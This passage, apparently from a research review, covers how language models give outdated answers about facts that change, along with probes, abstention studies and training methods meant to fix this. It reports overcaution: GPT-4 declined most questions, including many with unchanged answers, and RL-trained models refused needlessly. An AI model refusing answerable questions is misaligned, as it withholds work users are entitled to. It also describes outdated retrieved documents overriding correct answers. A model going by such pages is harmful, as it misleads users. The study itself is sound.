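| 2022 | A | Stale recall | The fact has drifted, and the model names someone who had left before the cutoff |
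| 2022 | B | Obsolete-current | The fact has drifted, and the model names the coach at the cutoff |
| 2022 | D | Confabulation | The fact has drifted, and the name matches no recorded coach |

A and B both count as stale answers here, whatever the cutoff. The anachronism is the same mistake as naming Rishi Sunak on New Year's Day 2026. On drifted facts, Llama 2 named a former holder less often (355 cases) than somebody with no match in the record (864), although some of those mismatches may come from gaps in Wikidata.

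Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to look for a signal of drift. The probe multiplies each number in a token's internal state by a weight and adds up the results, and it predicts drift if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions right as often as possible. The researchers read the numbers at the first word of the model's answer, trained the probe on 80 per cent of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about one fact on the same side of the split, so the probe couldn't rely on memorizing the label for a particular team.

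A probe could also have scored well by reacting to a year such as "2025" in the question, because most questions about drifted facts concerned recent years. With all years included, the AUROC (the chance that a random drifted fact scores higher than a random fact that hasn't drifted) was 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers used only years after each model's cutoff, it fell to between 0.80 and 0.93, which is the fairer figure.

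Existing methods for catching errors averaged 0.49 to 0.56 on the same task, close to chance. Some measure entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. Semantic entropy compares the meanings of several sampled answers. Neither helps when a model gives the same outdated name every time with high confidence. Only the drift probe learned from examples of drift, so the comparison tests whether confidence already indicates drift more than it ranks the methods.

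The probe's weights also point in a different direction from those of two similar probes for correctness and uncertainty, with cosine similarities no larger than 0.09 in absolute value (0 means perpendicular). This is limited evidence that the signals are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. A better test was to delete the correctness and uncertainty directions from the model's states and retrain the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by no more than 0.002, so the drift signal doesn't depend on those two directions, at least when it is read with a simple weighted sum.

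### What a limited number of checks can catch

The researchers also simulated a service that can check only 20 per cent of its answers against an outside source. Each method in the table ranks the questions, and the service checks those ranked highest.

| Method of choosing what to check | Share of stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
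| First-token entropy | 45% |
| Volatility baseline | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The volatility baseline doesn't look inside the model. It counts how often the post changed hands before the cutoff and applies the survival formula. With the drift probe, the share of right answers across all questions rose to 76.5 per cent, compared with 73.0 for first-token entropy and 71.7 for random checks. The simulation assumed that every check returns the right answer, so a real service would gain less. (First-token entropy also did much better here than the AUROC results for entropy would suggest, possibly because the two tests used different mixes of questions.)

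### Detecting change or predicting it

If the probe gives a high score to a fact that changed after the model's cutoff, the score reflects either older evidence that the change was coming or newer text that entered the model's training despite the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, and that later user preference data can contain small amounts of information about events after the cutoff.

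In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found that the confidence and internal representations of six models differed between facts that can change and facts that can't. Prediction is a simpler explanation for most of this result than knowledge of which facts may have expired. A probe could use the difference, together with signs of how recent the model's information is, to find the facts most likely to have expired.

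The drift probe must be using more than the past rate of change, however. On facts with at least one change before the cutoff, the volatility baseline had an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe 0.91. On the remaining 8 per cent of questions, which the baseline can't rank, the probe reached 0.78. But the baseline ignores when the current holder took office and when the next election is due, both of which a language model may have learned. Adding that information to the baseline would narrow the gap.

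Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal is specific to each model. They used facts that changed between two models' cutoffs, so each fact was out of date for the earlier model but not for the later one. The probe for the earlier model gave the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of cases. The wording of the questions can't explain this, because both models got the same ones.

The scores come from separate probes, so the result means little if the earlier model's probe also scores higher on facts that did not change between the cutoffs. The test also seems to include facts the probes were trained on, because one pair of models contributed 985 questions and a held-out fifth of the whole dataset would be only about 700, unless the researchers rotated the held-out facts, as they did in another test.

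Even if the effect is real, it fits prediction well. The later model has learned about the new coach, and a coach who has just started is less likely to have left by the question date than one who is already overdue for replacement.

Other results are consistent with this interpretation. The probe scored highest (0.95) on the quarter of facts that appear most often near dates in a large public collection of web text, and lowest (0.78) on facts that rarely do. When the researchers trained it on 17 kinds of fact and tested it on an eighteenth, it still averaged 0.82, so it had learned something more general than rules about particular kinds of fact, such as that coaches change often.

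A stricter test would use pairs of positions with the same history, the same time in office at the cutoff and the same date for the next election or contract renewal. In each pair, only one holder would have left, because of an accident or a sudden scandal. A probe that only predicts change should score 0.5 on these pairs, and a higher score would suggest leaked information. Until someone runs that test, the signal is best treated as an estimate of risk. It could flag "Keir Starmer" as an answer worth checking in December 2026, but nothing suggests it would contain any information about Andy Burnham taking over.

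### From a score to a spoken warning

A model needs an estimate of probability to say "there is about a one-in-three chance that this has changed". A high AUROC shows only that a probe usually ranks drifted facts above unchanged ones. Elbadry and colleagues balanced their training data so that drifted and unchanged facts were equally common. If only 20 per cent of the facts users ask about have drifted, a score that meant an 80 per cent chance of drift in the balanced data means only a 50 per cent chance. A developer would have to adjust the scores using realistic questions, repeat this as time passes, and test the result on changes that happened after the adjustment.

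The answer also has to reflect the probability. Software could add a sentence whenever the probability is high, or training could reward the model for stating it accurately. Models don't seem to do this reliably on their own. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites experiments in which probes of a model's internal states separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while the model's stated confidence was close to chance. According to *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a small group of model components raises stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

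Neither result is about facts that expire, and much recent work on stated confidence avoids them on purpose. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time. *Shared Doubt* (2026) filters out questions such as "who is the prime minister of japan" because the answer key might be out of date. Leaving these questions out is reasonable for a clean test, but it removes the cases in which a model can be sure of its sources and wrong about the present.

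The closest evidence is about whether models know where their own knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023 or a company's share price at the end of a month. In one prompt, the model was asked for the value. In another, it had to choose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value".

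GPT-5 gave the right value for 76 per cent of the facts that counted towards the knowledge score, but claimed to know only 38 per cent of the full set. When it answered that it didn't know, it was still right 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent for guessing. Llama 3.3 70B overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know the figures until early 2023, seven quarters longer.

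This isn't a test of stale answers, because an inflation figure for a past month doesn't expire. But the error affects any estimate of whether a fact still holds. Suppose a company changes its chief executive every four years on average, and a model's newest evidence about who holds the job is three years old. If the model dates that evidence seven quarters too late, it will estimate a 73 per cent chance that the name is still right, instead of 47 per cent.

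A model's statements about its own knowledge also depend heavily on the prompt. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each figure, the rate at which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 per cent. Its accuracy hardly changed, so a user would have seen the same remembered values presented as predictions.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models express temporal uncertainty. A quarter of its 3,000 questions are about events after the model's cutoff, and the rest ask about invented things, obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. The score rewards models for hedging or declining, avoiding unqualified false answers, and stating a confidence that matches their accuracy. Fourteen models scored between 0.31 and 0.81 on a scale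 from 0 to 1, and those that held back more were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer.

The combined score alone is a weak measure of temporal uncertainty. The model also isn't expected to be able to answer any of the questions, so one that always said "I don't know" would get full marks on two of the three parts. A useful test of temporal warnings also needs old facts that are still true, to check whether the model states them without a warning.

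### Withholding too much or too little

An early test with both kinds of question found a model that withheld almost everything. Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 their 322 questions, and it declined to answer 86 per cent of them. It declined 95 per cent of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79 per cent of those whose answers had not. Nearly half of its refusals therefore concerned answers that had stayed the same. (GPT-4 had newer training data than 2018, so the split is only a rough guide to which questions deserved a refusal.)

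Later models erred in the other direction. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they shouldn't answer definitively. One group, from FreshQA, consisted of questions whose answers had changed since the latest training cutoff among the models. The researchers counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstentions, along with refusals, so "It was Smith in 2023, but that may have changed" would have passed. Models that were more accurate elsewhere in the set were worse at abstaining on these questions.

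Across all types of question, larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the versions without it. These two often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when not to answer improved the results without causing many more needless refusals, so at least some of the failure was due to the instructions.

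Developers can also train a model to decline to answer, but it is hard to balance declining with answering. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on questions with a date and a document. Some questions had no correct answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, after her divorce in 1965. The answer is missing because of a gap in the record, not a change since the training cutoff, so the study tests whether models decline to answer temporal questions, but not whether they do so when their knowledge is stale.

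The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering correctly, or for saying "No Answer" when a question had no answer. In the easier set, 12.4 per cent of questions had no answer, and the model rarely declined. When the researchers raised that share to 50 per cent, it declined every time. A model can evidently learn how often to decline without learning which questions have no answer.

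The training also affected questions unrelated to dates. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, but it also refused 1,047 that it should have answered. After reinforcement learning on the easier temporal questions, needless refusals fell to 4, but correct refusals also fell, to 11.

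## Training experiments that attach dates to facts

Rewarding a model for saying "No Answer" changes how it responds, but it doesn't restore the dates missing from the training text. Other researchers have tried to supply those dates by writing the year in front of the text, training separate models on text from different periods, or fine-tuning models on the correct answers for a single year. These methods differ in how the resulting models answer an undated question such as "Who is the prime minister?"

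### A year in front of every sentence

Dhingra and colleagues, who described how undated text leads to averaging, also proposed the simplest remedy, which is to label training text with its year. They took T5, a model that fills gaps in text, and trained it further on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. Software extracted each article's date from its web address or page code, split the article into sentences, and hid a name or a date in each sentence for the model to restore. In the dated version, a label such as "year: 2014" came before every sentence.

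Only about 4 per cent of the sentences mentioned a year from that period, so the label usually supplied a date missing from the text. The date was approximate, because an article from 2014 may describe something that happened in 1990 or is due in 2016.

To test the model, Dhingra and colleagues built TempLAMA from the November 2020 version of Wikidata. They kept the facts that began or ended after 2010 and connected two entries with their own Wikipedia pages, about 482,000 in total. From these they chose the nine kinds of fact with the most questions whose answers changed over time, including sports teams, employers and heads of government. For the 1,000 most frequent subjects of each kind, they used a template to turn each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___". They made a separate copy for every year in which an answer held, which gave 50,310 questions.

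The researchers compared the dated model with two alternatives trained on the same news. One was a model trained without date labels. The other was a set of nine models, each trained on a single year's articles. Software sent each question to the model for its year, or to the 2018 model if the question was about a later year. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how many words an answer shares with the right one.

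| Training | Parameters | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 737 million | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine single-year models | 6.6 billion | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year before each sentence | 737 million | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The label raised the TempLAMA score by only 1.5 points for years covered by the training text, but the individual answers show the intended effect. The undated model named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, when asked who headed the British government in 2011, while the dated model named David Cameron. The undated model often answered with whoever was most prominent across the whole period.

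The benefit grew with model size. On TempLAMA, the label made no useful difference for a version with 110 million parameters but added 2.1 points for one with 11 billion. Today's largest models might gain more, although they also have to learn from a much longer period. The dated model's advantage shrank slightly when the researchers extended the training news back to 2004.

A model trained this way gives the answer that fits the year label, but someone has to supply a year with each question. The model also doesn't put the year in its answer, so it hasn't learned to re-anchor.

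### Confidence about later years

None of the T5 models predicted a TempLAMA fact that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it kept more of the answers that were still true.

The probabilities of the model trained with dates also reflected how likely an answer was to expire. Dhingra and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and moved the year forward, from 2019 to 2029. The date-trained model's confidence in the old answer fell faster if the fact had changed between 2010 and 2020 than if it hadn't. The survival formula gives the same pattern when the rate of change is estimated from a fact's history.

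In another test, the researchers wrote 86 questions about where people, events and landmarks would be in future years. They limited the answers to 200 large American cities or 249 countries, so that they could measure the model's entropy over a fixed list:

H = −Σ p(answer) × log₂ p(answer)

Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all its probability to one answer, and about 7.6 bits if it assigns equal probability to all 200 cities. A model should have low entropy for the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, and high entropy for the host city of a basketball event that moves every year.

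The dated model's entropy was highest for things that move often, and it rose as the year in the question got later. For things that seldom or never move, entropy stayed nearly flat until 2022, then began to rise even for landmarks, which is a mistake.

The undated model also became less certain about later years and put the three groups in the right order. A version of T5 without the extra news training stayed equally confident throughout. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on news spread evenly over several years, and the date labels added to it. The test had only 86 questions, with different numbers of plausible answers to each, so it can't show how accurate the probabilities were. The model still answered with only a name, so a user would see no warning.

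### Replacing an answer without losing the old one

Date labels reduced the training needed to update the model. Dhingra and colleagues continued training on a mixture of older articles and articles from 2019. The undated model improved on 2019 but got worse on earlier years, presumably because nothing in its input indicated that the new answers applied only to 2019. The dated model got only slightly worse on earlier years as long as the 2019 articles made up no more than 60 per cent of the mixture. With an even mixture, 10,000 further training steps gave the same result as retraining for 300,000 steps on all the years.

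If a model learned Starmer's name with the label "year: 2025", an update labelled "year: 2026" could add Burnham without making Starmer the wrong answer for 2025. That would help the model answer questions about both the past and the present.

### Guessing dates, and labelling other things

Training can also hide the date and make the model infer it from the text. TempoBERT (2022) uses this method, called time masking. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) credit time masking with sizeable gains on tests of sentence dating and detecting changes in word meaning. BiTimeBERT (2023) uses both the document date and the dates mentioned in the text. Wallat and colleagues list dating documents and filling in hidden time expressions among its training tasks.

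To attach a date to a claim from an undated page, a model needs to estimate when the page was written. Both systems were trained to make such estimates, but they build on BERT, an early model that produces representations of text and doesn't write answers. It is unclear whether a chatbot with the same training would use its estimates when answering a question.

Recent pretraining experiments have labelled documents with properties other than their dates. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 per cent of training. They left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240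 billion. A model trained without the final stage averaged 50.3 on unlabelled tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. A model trained on dated documents might need a similar stage, since most questions don't include a date.

Random strings worked as well as the website names, so the benefit came from marking which documents belonged together, whatever the label meant. Grouping wouldn't be enough for dates, because a model also has to learn that 2025 comes after 2024 and is closer to 2026 than 2024 is. Gao and colleagues didn't test dates separately, but they did try full web addresses, and the addresses of news articles often include a date.

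*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of adding URLs, quality scores and topic labels to training documents. With full URLs or detailed quality scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion. Coarse labels had no noticeable effect, even in a set with 576 categories. A year label has far fewer values, so it probably wouldn't speed up training in general, but it could still help with facts that change, which the general tests hardly measure. Some labels also helped when they came after the document and the model had to predict them, though they sped up training less. Putting a date there would apply the idea behind time masking to large-scale pretraining.

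Place raises a similar problem to time, because "the prime minister" refers to different people in London and Canberra. *MAPLE* (2026) kept the source address, country and continent of news articles during pretraining, which let a single model adapt its answers to a stated location. The address alone carried most of the information. An address alone wouldn't work for dates, because a British newspaper's website stays British, but "now" in its articles refers to a different date each day.

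### Why the order of the text matters

Even if every document has a date label, training must reward the model for using it. Zhao and Zhu (2026) studied this in *Specialists Learn Faster* using biographies of invented people, with 25,000 people in the smallest experiment. Each person appeared in 1,000 records dated from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays never changed, while each person's employer changed about ten times. Zhao and Zhu put a phrase such as "In 2010," before all, half or none of the records, and presented the records in chronological or shuffled order. They trained models with 110 to 682 million parameters.

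Models trained on dated records in shuffled order could answer questions about any of the years tested. When the records were in chronological order instead, the models did best on the period they had been trained on most recently and quickly got worse at earlier ones.

Zhao and Zhu explain this with the amount of information that a year adds:

value of the year = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, year)

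In the invented table of 1,000 sentences about British prime ministers, the entropy of the five names is about 2.1 bits without dates and 0 with exact document dates, so the dates provide about 2.1 bits of information. But if a model reads all 250 Starmer sentences in a row, every one has the same answer, so the date adds no information during that stretch. In the biographies, the year added at most 0.01 bits per record in chronological training and 0.69 bits in shuffled training.

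Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so a date label should be informative. But it wouldn't necessarily determine what the model answers when the question has no date. Only one of the arrangements Zhao and Zhu tried did well both on dated questions about the past and on undated questions about the latest value. It shuffled the older records and put the recent ones in chronological order.

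They also applied this arrangement to Gemma 2 9B after its ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. After a short extra training stage, its accuracy on undated questions about the present rose from 42 to 98 per cent. The extra text covered the recent period, so some of the gain may have come from facts the model hadn't known before.

The biography experiments support Dhingra and colleagues' finding about updates. Models trained on shuffled records without dates took a median of 88 to 118 steps, depending on model size, to rank a new value above the old one. With dates, they took 73 to 90. Models trained on the records in order took only 49 to 55, with or without dates, but most of them had lost the history needed to give a dated answer.

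In these experiments, the right answer to an undated question is the latest value in the training text, stated without qualification. A model that learns this perfectly from text in which Keir Starmer is the latest British prime minister will still name him in December 2026, even if he has left office by then.

### A separate model for each period

Separating the training text itself is a stricter way of keeping periods apart. Faro and colleagues divided web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trained a model with 480 million parameters, called an expert, on each one. When a question comes with a date, their system, TiMoE, switches off the experts trained on later text and combines the predictions of the rest:

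P(next token) = Σₖ wₖ × Pₖ(next token)

Here *k* runs over the remaining experts and the weights *w* add up to 1. The weights matter because older experts give older answers. Suppose somebody asks who was prime minister in 2018, and three experts give these probabilities (the numbers are invented).

| Expert | David Cameron | Theresa May | Equal weight | Weight favouring recent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
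| 2013–14 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| 2015–16 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| 2017–18 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.7 |

Switching off later experts prevents the system from using Boris Johnson's appointment in 2019, but it doesn't prevent answers that are too old. Faro and colleagues tried weighting the experts equally and also trained a small network, the router, to choose weights from the text of the question. With equal weights, Cameron comes first, at 0.53 to May's 0.37, although he resigned in 2016. With the router's weights, May leads by 0.62 to 0.28.

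Faro and colleagues tested the system with TSQA, a set of 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that changed between 2013 and 2024. Each wrong option comes from an earlier year, comes from a later year or is irrelevant, so the test can distinguish stale answers from those that use knowledge of the future. They report up to 15 per cent fewer future-knowledge errors, although according to their analysis of the answers, the system was especially good at avoiding past and irrelevant ones. The versions with a trained router were also about 3 per cent more accurate than ordinary models with roughly 3 billion parameters that were given the year in the prompt.

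Separating the text by date lowered TiMoE's scores on general tests. Its best version averaged 49.6 per cent across eight tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a single model trained on all the text. Each expert is trained on only part of the text, so it has less from which to learn grammar, science and other things that don't depend on the year.

The slices also don't always reflect when documents were written, because Faro and colleagues sorted them by the date on which software copied them from the web. A 2016 article that uses "currently" could therefore end up in the 2023–24 slice. And if a user asks about the present, the system has no later expert to switch off, so its main safeguard doesn't prevent stale answers.

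In *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve complete models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, also based on the date the text was copied. They wanted to test financial predictions without giving a model information about later events. To avoid leaks during fine-tuning, they built the practice questions and answers from each year's documents, allowing only words from the source and simple connecting words. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) uses less computation by training one model on progressively later text and saving a copy for each year from 1999 to 2024.

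Such models are useful for questions about what somebody could have known in 2018, but removing later facts from the training text doesn't necessarily teach a model to recognize questions about later events or to withhold an answer. When Yan and colleagues asked the 2024 model about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025, it invented an answer.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen year

Most developers start from a model already trained on a mix of text from different years. Zhao and colleagues tried to change which year's answers such a model tends to give. They used questions drawn from Wikipedia tables with dated rows. Llama 2's answers to these same questions had been most accurate for 2019. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found 185 correct.

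Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on the correct answers for 2022, the year of its training cutoff, using questions that didn't mention a year. They aimed to make the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, without teaching it new facts. They therefore chose 5,000 questions for which at least one of ten answers sampled from the model was close to the correct one.

The table gives scores for the largest version, with 70 billion parameters. The last column gives credit for an answer that was right in any year from 2000 to 2023.

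| Method | Right in 2022 | Right in any year |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2022, with examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the model's score for answers correct in 2022 by 62 per cent, but hardly changed its score for answers correct in any year. This is good evidence that the model had already stored many newer answers but tended to give older ones. After fine-tuning, its 2022 score was still only about half its any-year score, so many of its answers remained out of date. Naming the year in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning.

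The effect depended on the content of the fine-tuning answers. Zhao and colleagues found that training on answers from random years didn't move the model towards a recent date, while training on Natural Questions, an older set of questions and answers, moved it towards 2017. Developers who fine-tune a new model on old examples could therefore unintentionally make its answers older.

The method also works for earlier years. Fine-tuning towards 2010 raised the score on that year's answers to 2.8 times the original. The model scored best when the target year was 2019, and did worse for 2022 and 2023, probably because the training data contained less text about recent events. The result concerns which facts a model recalls, which is separate from its sense of the present, since the year-shifted fine-tuning and weight editing that van Adrichem and colleagues tried didn't reliably change the named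 year and the verb tense together.

Fine-tuning on a single year teaches a model to state its newest answer without qualification. If a user asks the fine-tuned Llama 2 in December 2026 who the prime minister is, it can at best name someone who held the office in 2022.

The adaptive version comes much closer to re-anchoring. For each training question, the researchers started at 2022 and went back year by year until one of the model's sampled answers matched the answer key. They then trained the model to state, before answering, that its latest knowledge for the question came from that year. They scored only the answer, so the results don't show how often the stated year was right.

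This method of choosing the year can also make old information look newer, because the label is the last year in which the answer was true according to the answer key, not the date of the evidence. Suppose the model learned from articles written in 2020 that Boris Johnson was prime minister. Johnson was still in office for part of 2022, so the procedure would label this knowledge "2022".

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trains a model to learn a new fact while keeping the old one for its own period. The model trains first on text containing the facts, then on pairs of answers, one of which it should prefer. On questions that named the earlier period, the score for the old fact rose from 0.782 after the first stage to 0.954 after the second. The usual form of preference training gave a worse overall result than the first stage alone, because most pairs differed mainly in style. Both stages included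 questions about the old facts, so the result shows that a model can keep two dated answers apart after training on them, but not that it can work out dates for other facts.

### The missing experiment on "currently"

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the word "currently". Dhingra and colleagues put a label with the year before their news text, which must have contained "currently" many times, but they didn't measure what the model learned from those sentences. Zhao and Zhu's undated records come closest to a controlled test, but their example says that a person "worked at" a company, so it is in the past tense and doesn't include "currently".

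A direct test could use the same kind of invented biographies, with "currently" in some of them and different labels for different groups of people.

| Label before the sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | "Ana Reyes currently works at Norvik" |
| "Written in March 2015" | "Ana Reyes currently works at Norvik" |
| "Written in March 2015" | "Ana Reyes works at Norvik" |
| A randomly chosen date | "Ana Reyes currently works at Norvik" |

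After training on shuffled records, the experiment would ask the model "Where did Ana Reyes work in March 2015?" If the model had learned that "currently" refers to the document date, it should answer correctly for people whose only dates were in the labels. Comparing the second and third rows would show whether "currently" helps or hinders the model. The random dates would test whether the benefit comes from the date itself or from having any label.

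The researchers could then fine-tune copies of the model, each on one of four kinds of answer. The copies would learn to give the latest known employer alone, the employer with the date of the source, the employer with the probability that it has changed, or a refusal. The researchers would ask each copy where people currently work, with question dates from a month to several years after the last record. Some questions should ask about birthdays, which don't change, to detect a model that adds warnings to every answer.

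Another advantage of invented facts is that researchers can choose how fast they change. If people change jobs every two and a half years on average, the chance that an answer has expired after one year is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent. An estimate of "about one in three" would be right for a job but wrong for a birthday, and the researchers could check both exactly. Models with 110 million parameters, the smallest that Zhao and Zhu used, may be enough for the first stage. The second stage needs a model that can write whole answers. Researchers would then have to test on real news, since journalists don't write from templates.

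## Experiments that give the model a date or a document

A developer who can't retrain a model can still put missing information into its prompt. Today's date lets the model work out how old its knowledge is, and a retrieved page may contain facts newer than its training data. Researchers have tested how well models use each.

### What today's date can add

Many models get the date from a chat template, which formats a conversation before it reaches the model. Each of the six templates in *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) adds a date, and five take it from the computer's clock. *Dating the Model* tried every day of 2024 and found none that consistently helped on unrelated benchmarks, so the effect of such hidden dates on those benchmarks looks like noise.

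Given today's date, the model can work out how much time has passed and use the survival formula to lower its confidence that the answer is still Starmer to about 63 per cent, but it can't get Burnham's name from the date.

Giving a model today's date is more useful if its training text mentions a plan. Vietnam adopted the resolution to merge its provinces on 12 June 2025, and the mergers took effect on 1 July. A model with a training cutoff between those dates would have learned only about the plan, but given today's date, it could infer that the mergers had probably happened.

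A date can also lead a model to give a newer fact that it has already learned. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for cases in which a model preferred a former office-holder to the successor, but a dated question reversed the preference. These cases made up 4 to 10 per cent of the changes of office-holder for which the model could produce the newer name. In 61 to 81 per cent of these cases, the model gave the newer name after a one-line date prefix. Because they chose cases in which a dated question helped, the figures don't measure how often a date corrects stale answers in general.

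The position of the date matters too. Phan and Nguyen asked 12 models about old Vietnamese wards, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and today's date in the system prompt. Ten gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of answers. Putting "as of" and a date in the question worked better, lowering GPT-6's share of such answers by 74 percentage points. With reasoning on, adding the date to the question eliminated these answers for seven of eight models.

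Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may set what the model treats as the present, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. This would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a system prompt can change the year a model names without changing its verb tense. Offering models a tool that returned the date hardly helped. With reasoning off, five of six models never used it unless told to. GPT-6-Luna used it for 29 per cent of questions, and gave the old province every time.

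### Telling a model that it is an earlier year

To test a model's forecasts on past events, researchers sometimes tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. The results show how well a date in the prompt controls which facts the model uses.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, using 1,667 questions. The first told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it had learned nothing after that. The second let the model reason silently but forbade it to use later events.

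| What the model had to ignore | Example, with the imposed cutoff | Expected answer | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed fact | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| An event that affected the answer | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

The Olympics question is harder because it doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021. The model has to ignore the pandemic as well as the date the Games took place.

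The success rates are based on lenient scoring. For facts and events, the model chose between two answers, and any change from its usual answer counted as success. For word meanings, a small shift towards the older definition was enough. Gao, Zhang and colleagues suspect undated training text is one cause of the failures, but didn't test this.

The low figure for the third kind of question also depends on the model and the choice of questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, succeeded on 70 to 72 per cent of these questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. On those questions, GPT-4o changed its answer 57 per cent of the time with the first prompt, compared with 14 per cent in the original study.

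Asai and colleagues raised this to 74 per cent by having GPT-4o restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years before answering. Asking it only to think step by step lowered the rate to 29 per cent. They suggest that open-ended reasoning brings up later events, whereas a short list of dated facts keeps the model within the period.

An answer can avoid mentioning later events and still depend on them. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to estimate the probability of events that had already been decided, and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. They scored each estimate by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Models did better when the outcome predated their training cutoff, and the instruction removed only 48 per cent of this advantage.

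Harder questions don't seem to explain the rest. On questions decided in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. But the two models did about equally well on events that neither could have learned about.

Models trained to reason had a larger remaining advantage than the others, even though nearly 99 per cent of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek-R1's success on questions like the one about the Olympics. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model reconstruct what someone in 2018 would have expected, but doesn't keep later knowledge out of its probabilities.

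### How one outdated page can replace a correct answer

A retrieved page can supply newer facts, which a date alone can't, but "currently" on that page refers to the page's date. The model again has to work out that date, and it has a better chance than with undated training text because the page may show it. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses test documents that describe the current state of affairs and whose only sign of age is a date.

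*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether outdated documents can make a model abandon a correct answer. It collected 317 changes in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, including the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that had for four decades required judges to defer to government agencies.

The researchers asked each question without a document and kept those the model answered correctly. They then added one outdated recommendation, based on an official source and labelled with its year, and asked again. The table shows how often the model no longer gave the right answer to the medical questions.

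| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Document and its year only | 30% | 37% |
| Document called "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Instruction to follow the document if it conflicts with prior knowledge | 66% | 75% |

The last row partly measures how well the model follows instructions, because the prompt instructs it to prefer the document. The first row is a fairer test, although it covers only 51 to 53 questions per model. The words "most current" clearly affected Qwen, but the small rise for Llama could be due to chance.

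More accurate models can fail in the same way. GPT-5.5 initially answered 83 medical questions correctly, but 74 of those answers were no longer correct after it saw an outdated document. Up-to-date documents didn't lead any of the six open models in that test to change a correct medical answer to a wrong one, so the mere presence of a document wasn't the problem.

### Publication dates and expiry dates

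In a further test, Ahmed and colleagues used 50 changes for which official sources showed when the old advice stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document with two question dates, one before the change, when the old answer was right, and one after, when it was wrong.

The table shows how many percentage points less often each model gave the old answer on the later date. A perfect model would score 100.

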